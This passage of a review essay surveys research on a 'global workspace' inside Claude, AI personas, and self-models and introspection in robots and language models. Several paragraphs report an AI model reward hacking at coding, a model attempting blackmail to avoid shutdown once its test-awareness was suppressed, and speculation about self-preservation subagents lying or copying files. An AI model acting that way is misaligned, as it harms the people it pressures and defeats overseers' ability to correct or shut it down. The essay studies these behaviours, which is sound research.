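where the average runs over 1,000 texts and all the later positions in them. The model's own final step then converts the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Averaging matters because it picks out activity that tends to make a word available in general, not activity that happens to produce it in one sentence. The researchers call the patterns they can build from a few of these word directions the J-space.

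The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes work separately, and a small shared store makes selected information available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues tested for five functions of such a store.

| Function | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Ask the model to think of a sport, then swap "soccer" for "rugby" in the J-space | It named rugby |
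| Deliberate control | Ask it to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence | "Nine" and then "seven" appeared in successive layers |
| Reasoning | Ask how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and swap "spider" for "ant" | The answer changed from 8 to 6 |
| Flexible use | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about capitals, languages and continents | Each answer changed to suit China |
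| Selectivity | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model works on a Spanish text | It named Victor Hugo as an author in the text's language, but continued the text in Spanish |

These examples are the clearest cases. In 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, like the one about the spider, the swap produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time. In 192 tests of flexible use, it did so 76 times, and 101 times when its strength was doubled. The swap worked worst for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in a way the lens cannot detect.

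The J-space affects the model's answers far more than its size suggests. When the researchers split the activity for a concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, the inside part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. Yet swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

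Some information guides the model's output without entering the J-space. When Claude continued a fixed-width text, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties didn't affect the line breaks. When researchers asked for the line width, numbers did appear, and the same change moved Claude's answer from 46 to 65. Similarly, the woman who calls her bus punctual but leaves early for it could be acting on information that she doesn't use when she describes the bus.

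### A meeting place or a common format

The J-space has several structural features of a workspace. It carries meaningful content only in the middle layers, from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network. It typically holds about 25 active word directions at once, which account for less than a tenth of the variation in activity. The next processing step amplifies these directions up to ten times as strongly as random ones, and a small set of components copies them to later positions in the text.

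Removing the strongest J-space directions left classification and simple recall almost intact but severely damaged reasoning through unwritten steps. With those directions removed, Claude solved mathematics problems much better when it could write out its working, so writing can apparently replace some of what the J-space does. Anthropic's summary is therefore too broad when it describes the damage as a loss of Claude's "higher-order cognitive functions".

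Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found the brain theory's whole architecture. They found no clearly separate specialised processors that compete to enter the workspace, and a language model has no loops within a single pass through its layers. They saw some competition for space, but could not establish that it works like the theory's sudden "ignition". They take no position on subjective experience and think the lens gives an incomplete picture, partly because it can identify only concepts expressed by a single vocabulary item.

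Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* lists the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the developers of global workspace theory, as invited commentators. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report that the findings were still changing, partly in response to their questions, while they corresponded with one of the researchers. The work therefore faced expert criticism early, though this is not the same as independent replication.

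The missing processors matter most for a partitioned model of mind, because a shared space can only connect separate parts if each has something of its own to contribute. The swaps show that many operations can read "France" in the same form, as we would expect of a common format, but they don't show that one part put the word there for another. The capacity limit doesn't show this either. When Claude read a list of animals followed by colours, the colours quickly displaced the animals from the J-space, but that doesn't imply that Claude has separate subagents for animals and colours.

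"Common format" is therefore the safer description. To show that parts interact through the J-space, researchers would have to find two circuits that work on different information, then show that blocking the J-space stops each from affecting the other.

### Rival agents, changing styles or simulated characters

The personas in these networks could be subagents that compete for control, variations in the style of one system, or characters that a single predictor simulates. Subagents should keep pursuing their own goals after the conversation moves on, but Lu and colleagues found little sign of this. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position along the Assistant Axis, and the model's previous position seemed to matter much less.

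In one conversation, a prompt turned Qwen into a broker of inside information, and it answered several unethical requests. After some ordinary questions about trading, the model's activity returned to the range typical of the assistant. When it was then asked to help with a fake passport, it refused in half of the reruns. If the broker were a subagent with its own goal, a few requests for explanations should not have displaced it so easily.

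A persona affects what a model will help with as well as how it sounds. This effect depends on the character itself as well as its distance from the assistant along the axis. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave harmful answers more often.

The third reading fits better. A language model first learns to continue texts by many kinds of people, and developers then train it to continue as an assistant. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from trained assistants and applied it to versions of Gemma and Llama without that later training. Those versions then described themselves more often as therapists or consultants. Much of the assistant's character was therefore available before assistant training. Betley's security class also fits this reading, because the insecure code was similar in both sets of examples but only one set suggested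 a character who deceives users.

But the later assistant training seems to make the model treat one character differently from the rest. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a message from a user who had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and whose pain had gone. While Claude was still reading the message, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous". In the version without assistant training, it showed words such as "pain" and "now". When the trained model played another character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared just before its reply, but they did not in the version without assistant training. The trained model seems to represent the role as a departure from its usual character, whereas a neutral simulator would treat all characters alike.

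Some of the lens readings look like conflict. The researchers asked Claude to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the start of its answer so that it chose the option it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. Yet in 88 per cent of cases Claude then argued for the option it had been given, and it almost never reversed the choice. Whatever "BUT" represents did not control the answer or visibly compete to control it. A single system that registers a mismatch between its text and its usual preferences would behave the same way.

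The lens also picked up signs of emergent misalignment. Researchers had trained a model on documents about cheating in programming tasks, then rewarded it for coding in settings where it learned to cheat. The model then misbehaved more broadly. When a user made an ordinary request for a program to check credit card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". The same words appeared when the model had been trained only on the documents, before any rewards. The researchers counted these words but did not remove them to see whether the cheating stopped, so the words could be traces of what the model had read.

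Support for theories of opposed personas, such as Lee and colleagues' pooling model, would require an intervention that reveals a suppressed goal. The closest result comes from a test in which Claude learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed J-space directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", which indicate that Claude recognises a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 runs. A subagent for self-preservation may have been waiting for an opportunity to act, but a single system could also act differently when it no longer represents the situation as unreal. If there is such a subagent, researchers should be able to find a direction that also promotes other ways of avoiding shutdown, such as lying or copying files. Removing that direction should reduce all of these actions, even when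 they would serve some other purpose equally badly.

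## Tests of self-models in artificial systems

The Sokoban agent has a simple self-model but no component dedicated to it. Some other researchers have given a system an explicit self-model and compared that system with one that lacks it. Others have asked language models about themselves and checked the answers.

### Where a self-model could be

Any world model contains some information about the agent that uses it, such as a warehouse robot's 70 per cent chance of a successful grip. Suppose the robot now fails four times in a row with one box. If it stores only a success rate for each box, it will lower its estimate for that box alone. If it also stores a success rate for its gripper, it can infer that the gripper may be damaged and expect more failures with every box, including boxes it has not tried since. A self-model can therefore be the part of a world model that describes the agent,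 rather than a separate component, as long as the agent can correct that part without relearning everything else.

In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) list a self-model as one of seven components of a world model for agents that run on language models. The others are general knowledge and models of the agent's tools, its environment, other agents, its task, and causes and effects. They accept that the components overlap in practice and separate them mainly to organise their analysis.

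A partial self-model avoids infinite regress, an old worry about self-models. A complete model of an agent would have to include the model itself, which would include a model of the model, and so on. Suppose instead that an agent stores 1,000 numbers, of which 20 describe the agent, including its battery level, gripper strength and forecast error rate. The error rate describes the agent's own models, but it is a single number and does not require a second copy of the other 19. The regress is an obstacle only for an agent that tries to simulate its entire decision process before each decision, because the simulation would have to include itself.

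### Robots that learn their own shape

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described in *Science* a four-legged robot that worked out how its own body fitted together. It moved its joints, recorded its sensor readings, and generated several candidate models of its body that could explain the readings. It then chose the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, because the result would rule out more models. Once it had a good model, it used the model to find a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its self-model and found a different gait.

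Robots that chose informative movements built better self-models than robots that moved at random. The experiment did not include a robot that relearned to walk by trial and error without a self-model, so it shows that a self-model can support recovery but not that recovery requires one. The practical advantage of a self-model is that most of the trial and error takes place in simulation, where falling over does no harm.

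In a 2025 follow-up study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson had robots learn to predict their own shape and movement from short videos of themselves. The robots used these predictions to plan movements and to detect and recover from damage. Both studies support keeping information about the body where an agent can revise it without changing its model of its surroundings, since damage such as losing part of a leg changes only the robot.

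### A model of one's own attention

In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) tested whether an agent controls its attention better if it has a model of that attention, which they call an attention schema. A ball falls through a ten-by-ten grid in ten steps, and the agent has to catch it with a paddle. At each step, every pixel without the ball has a 50 per cent chance of turning black, which hides the ball. This noise does not affect a three-by-three spotlight that the agent can move. The agent gains half a point for each step on which the ball is in the spotlight and loses half a point otherwise. It gains two points for catching the ball and loses two for missing it.

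The attention schema is a second grid that shows where the spotlight is but contains no information about the ball. With this grid, the agent learned to follow the ball and catch it. When the researchers disabled the grid after training, the agent did much worse, but a network may well fail if it loses any input it has learned to rely on. An agent that never had the second grid is a fairer comparison, and it learned poorly.

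Wilterson and Graziano argue that even this agent had enough information to learn the task. It could, in principle, have found the spotlight by looking for a clean patch in the noise. But nine random pixels include at most one black pixel about 2 per cent of the time, and the grid contains dozens of three-by-three patches, so false matches are common. The schema gave the agent information about itself that was hard to get any other way, but the agent did not have to build the schema, because the designers had already connected it to the spotlight.

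In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) removed that connection. Their agent had a second grid containing a black square that it could move freely. The table gives average scores with the same amount of noise.

| Agent | Following the ball (maximum 4) | Catching the ball (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the square as it has learned to | 3.74 | 1.73 |
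| Square always matches the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Square moves at random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| No square at any time | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent learned to use the square to keep track of its spotlight. A separate network could work out the spotlight's exact position 60 per cent of the time from the noisy picture alone, and 81 per cent of the time when it also had the square. The square provided hints that the picture lacked but did not copy the spotlight's movements, and the agent did about as well with these hints as with an exact copy. This is direct evidence that a partial self-model can be useful.

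The square made the most difference at intermediate levels of noise. With no noise, the agent could see the ball anywhere, and with maximum noise, everything outside the spotlight was black, which made the spotlight easy to find. An agent benefits most from a self-model when it cannot easily work out its own state from what it observes.

The experiment does not show that this self-model needs a separate component. The designers supplied the second grid and removed the memory of earlier steps that Wilterson and Graziano's agent had. The square may have helped because it was one of the few places where the agent could keep a record. An agent with an ordinary memory and no second grid might spread the same information through its network.

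A model of one's own attention may also help with understanding others. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that agents with an attention schema were better at classifying the attention of other agents, and their own attention was easier for others to classify. Pairs of agents that had to predict each other to paint a scene together also did better with a schema. The researchers found that a general increase in the networks' complexity did not explain these gains.

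### Networks that predict their own activity

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to predict some of their own internal activity while they learned an ordinary task. The tasks were recognising handwritten digits, classifying small pictures, and judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. Training reduced

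*w*₁ × (error on the task) + *w*₂ × average of (*â* − *a*)²,

where *a* is the actual activity of an internal unit, *â* is the network's prediction of it, and the two weights set the importance of each goal. The network predicts the activity of certain layers but not the predictions themselves, so there is no regress.

The self-predicting networks were simpler than networks that had only the ordinary task. The weights in their last layer were closer together, and by one estimate they effectively used fewer parameters. Their accuracy was mostly the same or slightly lower, though it was a little higher for film reviews. The smallest digit networks failed to learn their task when self-prediction was weighted too heavily.

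Premakumar and colleagues conclude that a network learns to predict itself partly by making itself easier to predict. A less interesting explanation may be that the network reduces its error simply by becoming less active. For example, if a unit's activity is 4 and the network predicts 3, the squared error is 1. If training halves both numbers, the squared error falls to 0.25, although the prediction is still too low by a quarter.

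A commenter raised this objection to *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, a post in which the researchers discuss the work, and suggested a comparison with networks that are penalized for large activity but don't predict themselves. The researchers replied that self-prediction also depends on how the activities of different units vary together, but they agreed that the comparison, which they had not yet made, was a good idea. Another reason for doubt is that, in the digit networks, the layer that makes the prediction receives the activity it has to predict. It could in principle just copy that activity, although the researchers found that it did not learn to do so exactly.

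A self-model is more useful if it can predict the effects of changes the system has not yet experienced. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built a system that disables or alters its own parts, measures the effect on its performance, and learns to predict the effects of other changes. Predicting these effects is harder than ranking the parts by importance. Suppose parts A and B do the same job, so that removing either one alone has no effect but removing both lowers accuracy by 40 points. Testing the parts one at a time and adding up the effects would give a predicted loss of zero.

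In an artificial network whose organisation Tomaszewski knew in advance, the system learned to identify redundant pairs like this one, but it did not reliably identify parts that depend on working together. When the number of pairs it tested rose from 4 to 56, its average error on untested pairs fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. A control version given the same measurements, but with the results assigned to the wrong pairs, had an error of 0.0740, compared with 0.0138 for the version given the correct results. The system's predictions therefore depended on what each experiment had shown about particular parts.

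The self-model also helped the system choose how to rearrange itself. The shortfall from the best available choice was 0.26 when the system used the model's predictions and 0.38 when it chose at random. But the self-model did not significantly outperform a simpler rule that relied directly on the recorded effects. In a larger image-recognition network, it was no more robust than a direct search for repairs with the same budget. Choosing informative experiments was no more efficient than choosing them at random, unlike in Bongard's robot. An outside program with the same measurements could have made the same predictions, so this is self-knowledge by inference rather than introspection.

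### An agent that infers its own pain

*Exploration Through Introspection* (Petrowski and Gašić, 2026) gives agents in a seven-by-seven grid a belief about whether they are "in pain". The agents have to find food and stay on it. At each step, an agent receives a "happiness" value, which can depend on whether it found food, whether things went better than it expected, and how its reward compares with a target level. The agent treats a value below zero as a sign of pain, updates the probability that it is in pain, and subtracts a multiple of that probability from its reward.

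Suppose an agent with the "normal" settings thinks there is a 20 per cent chance it is in pain. It first allows for the possibility that its state has changed, which raises the probability to 22 per cent. A bad observation is eight times as likely when the agent is in pain as when it is not, so a bad observation would raise the probability to 69 per cent. A good observation would lower it to 6 per cent.

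The table shows how many of 5,000 steps the best agents of each type spent on the food when its location changed regularly. The complete results are in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026).

| What happiness depends on | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
| Expectations only | 2,371 | 3,896 | 4,198 |
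| Comparison with a target only | 4,171 | 4,173 | 4,178 |
| All three | 4,195 | 4,210 | 4,236 |

Petrowski and Gašić's settings cast doubt on their conclusion that an agent performs better when it models one of its own aversive states. The agents with "chronic" pain did best in every row of the results, but nothing they observe can change their belief about whether they are in pain. They expect a bad observation 60 per cent of the time either way, so the probability they assign to being in pain stays at about 78 per cent. Petrowski and Gašić note that chronic pain works much like subtracting a fixed amount from the reward.

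The same is true of normal pain in the first row. When happiness depends only on food, it never falls below zero, so the agent never sees a sign of pain, and its belief that it is in pain settles at about 5 per cent. It still did almost twice as well as the agent without pain. A fixed penalty could explain this if the agents start by giving every move a value of zero, as is common. Each move that leads to no food then looks worse than an untried move, which encourages the agent to explore. The agents in the third row already compare their reward with a fixed target, which also subtracts a constant, and pain brought them no significant benefit. To show that self-knowledge helps, an agent that infers its pain would have to beat an agent with the best constant penalty.

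### Asking language models about themselves

Most language models have no component designed as a self-model, so researchers test them by asking them questions about themselves. But a model may draw its answers from text about language models in its training data, or infer plausible ones from the conversation, much as the split-brain patient did. A good test therefore uses questions that an outside observer with the same evidence could not answer as well.

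In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model could. They trained the first model to answer questions about what it would do, such as what the second letter of its reply to a certain prompt would be. They trained the second to answer the same questions about the first, using examples of the first model's real behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself shifted towards the new behaviour. The models showed no advantage in predicting themselves on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a longer piece of writing.

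A model could pass this test by computing its reply internally and then giving the second letter. This would be a form of privileged access, since the other model cannot run the same computation, but it wouldn't require a stored description of the model's habits. GPT-4o may also have done badly because it works differently from Llama. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) addressed this second problem in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by comparing very similar models. They asked 21 open models about grammar and likely next words, then compared the answers with the probabilities each model gave to the words themselves. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched a similar model's. Unlike Binder's models, these were not specially trained to predict their own behavior, so the two results are compatible.

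*Tell Me About Yourself* (Jan Betley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can describe tendencies it acquired in training. The researchers trained models to choose riskier options in economic decisions, using examples that never described the choices as risky. The models then described themselves as bold or risk-seeking. Models trained to write insecure code also reported that their code was less secure. Some models could tell better than chance whether they had a backdoor (an unusual behaviour that occurs only after a certain trigger), but they usually could not say what the trigger was.

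The new training examples contained no descriptions of these models, so the models were not repeating any. But the training may have done something simpler than give them knowledge of their choices. Atticus Wang and colleagues (2025) found that several results of this kind can arise when training adds roughly the same direction to a network's activity in every situation. A direction for risk could make both risky choices and the word "bold" more likely. The self-description would then be true and have the same cause as the behaviour, but the model might be just as inclined to call anyone bold. Betley's group also found that models could learn different habits for different characters and describe each character's habits without mixing them up, which counts against the simplest form of this explanation.

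### Noticing a change inside

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) added a pattern for a concept, such as writing in capital letters, to the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models. He told the model that researchers might insert a thought and asked whether it noticed one. The concept did not appear in the conversation, so the model could not find it by reading. The model also had to report the thought before writing anything related to it, because otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own words.

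With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the inserted concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 runs with no insertion, it never reported an inserted thought. Lindsey also asked unrelated questions to which the answer was no, to check that the insertions did not make the model answer yes to everything.

These reports are informative because false alarms are rare, but a failure to report is only weak evidence that nothing was inserted. In 200 trials, half of them with an insertion, Opus would correctly report about 20 insertions and miss about 80. One hundred runs without a false alarm are still compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent, which matters if insertions are rare. If only one trial in 100 had an insertion and the false-alarm rate were 3 per cent, about 94 per cent of the model's reports would be wrong.

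Later work suggests that models may detect a change without being able to identify it. Ely Hahami and colleagues (2025) found the same 20 per cent success rate in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, but performance collapsed when they asked the question differently or offered multiple-choice answers. The model was better at judging the inserted pattern's strength, with up to 70 per cent accuracy on a task where guessing would give 25 per cent.

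In *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (2026), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated Lindsey's test with large open models and found that the models detected insertions in two ways. One was inference, because an insertion can make the prompt look unusual to the model. The other was more direct, and only this one counts as introspection by the definition used here. It gave the models little information about what had been inserted, and when they guessed wrongly they tended to name common, concrete things such as an apple.

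Models may also detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues inserted concepts into an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model answered that it had noticed nothing, but its middle layers contained clear signs of detection. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in a language model, the detection rate rose from less than 1 per cent to about 40 per cent, with few additional false alarms. A 20 per cent success rate therefore applies only to one model and one set of instructions, and later models could do much better or worse. The workspace experiments, in which swapping one inner word for another changed the sport that Claude named, also suggest that some reports depend on inner states.

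### Fragments of a self-model

An agent has to keep track of what it can do throughout a long task and use that information to choose its next step. Upreti and colleagues describe the self-models of current language-model agents as fragmentary and mostly limited to confidence about a single step. As evidence, they cite MIRROR, a set of tests that covered sixteen models from eight laboratories. All the models failed to predict their performance on combinations of tasks, and their self-knowledge often did not carry over to other subjects or change after feedback.

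Suppose a model correctly answers 80 per cent of questions about dates and 70 per cent of questions about percentages. If its mistakes on the two are independent, it should correctly answer about 56 per cent of questions that require both. A model could accurately estimate how well it does on each kind of question and still greatly overestimate how well it does when they are combined.

Models may also have useful information about their reliability and fail to act on it. An agent might rate a calculation as doubtful but submit it without checking. Upreti and colleagues call this monitoring without control. They propose to measure it by giving agents tasks of varying difficulty, including impossible ones, and comparing the agents' predictions with their results and effort. They have not yet run these tests.

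They also recommend giving the agent a separate list of its abilities that it could consult and correct. They expect agents with explicit world models to do better on their criteria, but accept that an undivided network could meet them too. In the volume from Alon and colleagues, Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel describe a small example of the explicit approach. They gave SAMI, a program that introduces online students to one another, a description of the steps in its own reasoning. If a student born in Seoul objects that she lives in Atlanta, the program finds the step where it misread her location, corrects its records and explains the mistake. It completed the correction in 15 of 20 test cases. But the designers wrote the possible repairs in advance, and Kim and colleagues do not report how well the program would do without the self-description.

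In the same volume, Vignesh Natarajkumar, Takayuki Ito and Rafik Hadfi test whether models act as they say they will. Four Qwen 2.5 models played a game in which the winning number is the one closest to half the average. Before choosing, each model wrote down what it expected the average to be and what it and the others intended to play. The larger models chose numbers that fitted their stated intentions. The smallest often chose a number above its own estimate of the average, even though the target was half that average. The larger models could have been following their own written plan, so the test measures consistency rather than introspection.

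### Representing a conflict

None of these experiments shows a system representing a conflict between its own parts, though a few come close. Bongard's robot measured how much its candidate self-models disagreed and used the result to choose its next movement. But it was not committed to any of the candidates, so it was uncertain rather than in conflict, like someone who can think of two places where she might have left her keys. The agent that submits a calculation it rates as doubtful behaves rather like a person with akrasia. However, it might represent its doubt without representing that its action goes against that doubt.

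Another of Lindsey's tests comes closer. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude usually said the word was a mistake. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to Claude's earlier activity, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. Claude therefore seems to compare what it wrote with some trace of what it was going to write. This comparison can detect a mismatch between an intention and an action, but Lindsey caused the mismatch himself, and a system with only one goal could detect it too.

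A more direct test could use an agent whose subagents the designer already knows. Suppose two subagents assign the following values to going west and going east.

| Situation | Food subagent: west, east | Water subagent: west, east | Total: west, east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 6, 2 |
| Conflict | 5, 0 | 1, 2 | 6, 2 |

If arbitration adds the values, the agent goes west in both situations, and the totals don't show which situation it is in. The researchers could train part of the agent to report conflict in some situations, then test it in new situations where the totals are the same. They would also have to change one subagent's values directly, without changing what the agent sees, and check that the report changed too. Otherwise, the agent might only have learned which surroundings usually come with conflict. The test would be much harder to run on a language model,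 because researchers would first have to find two subagents inside it.
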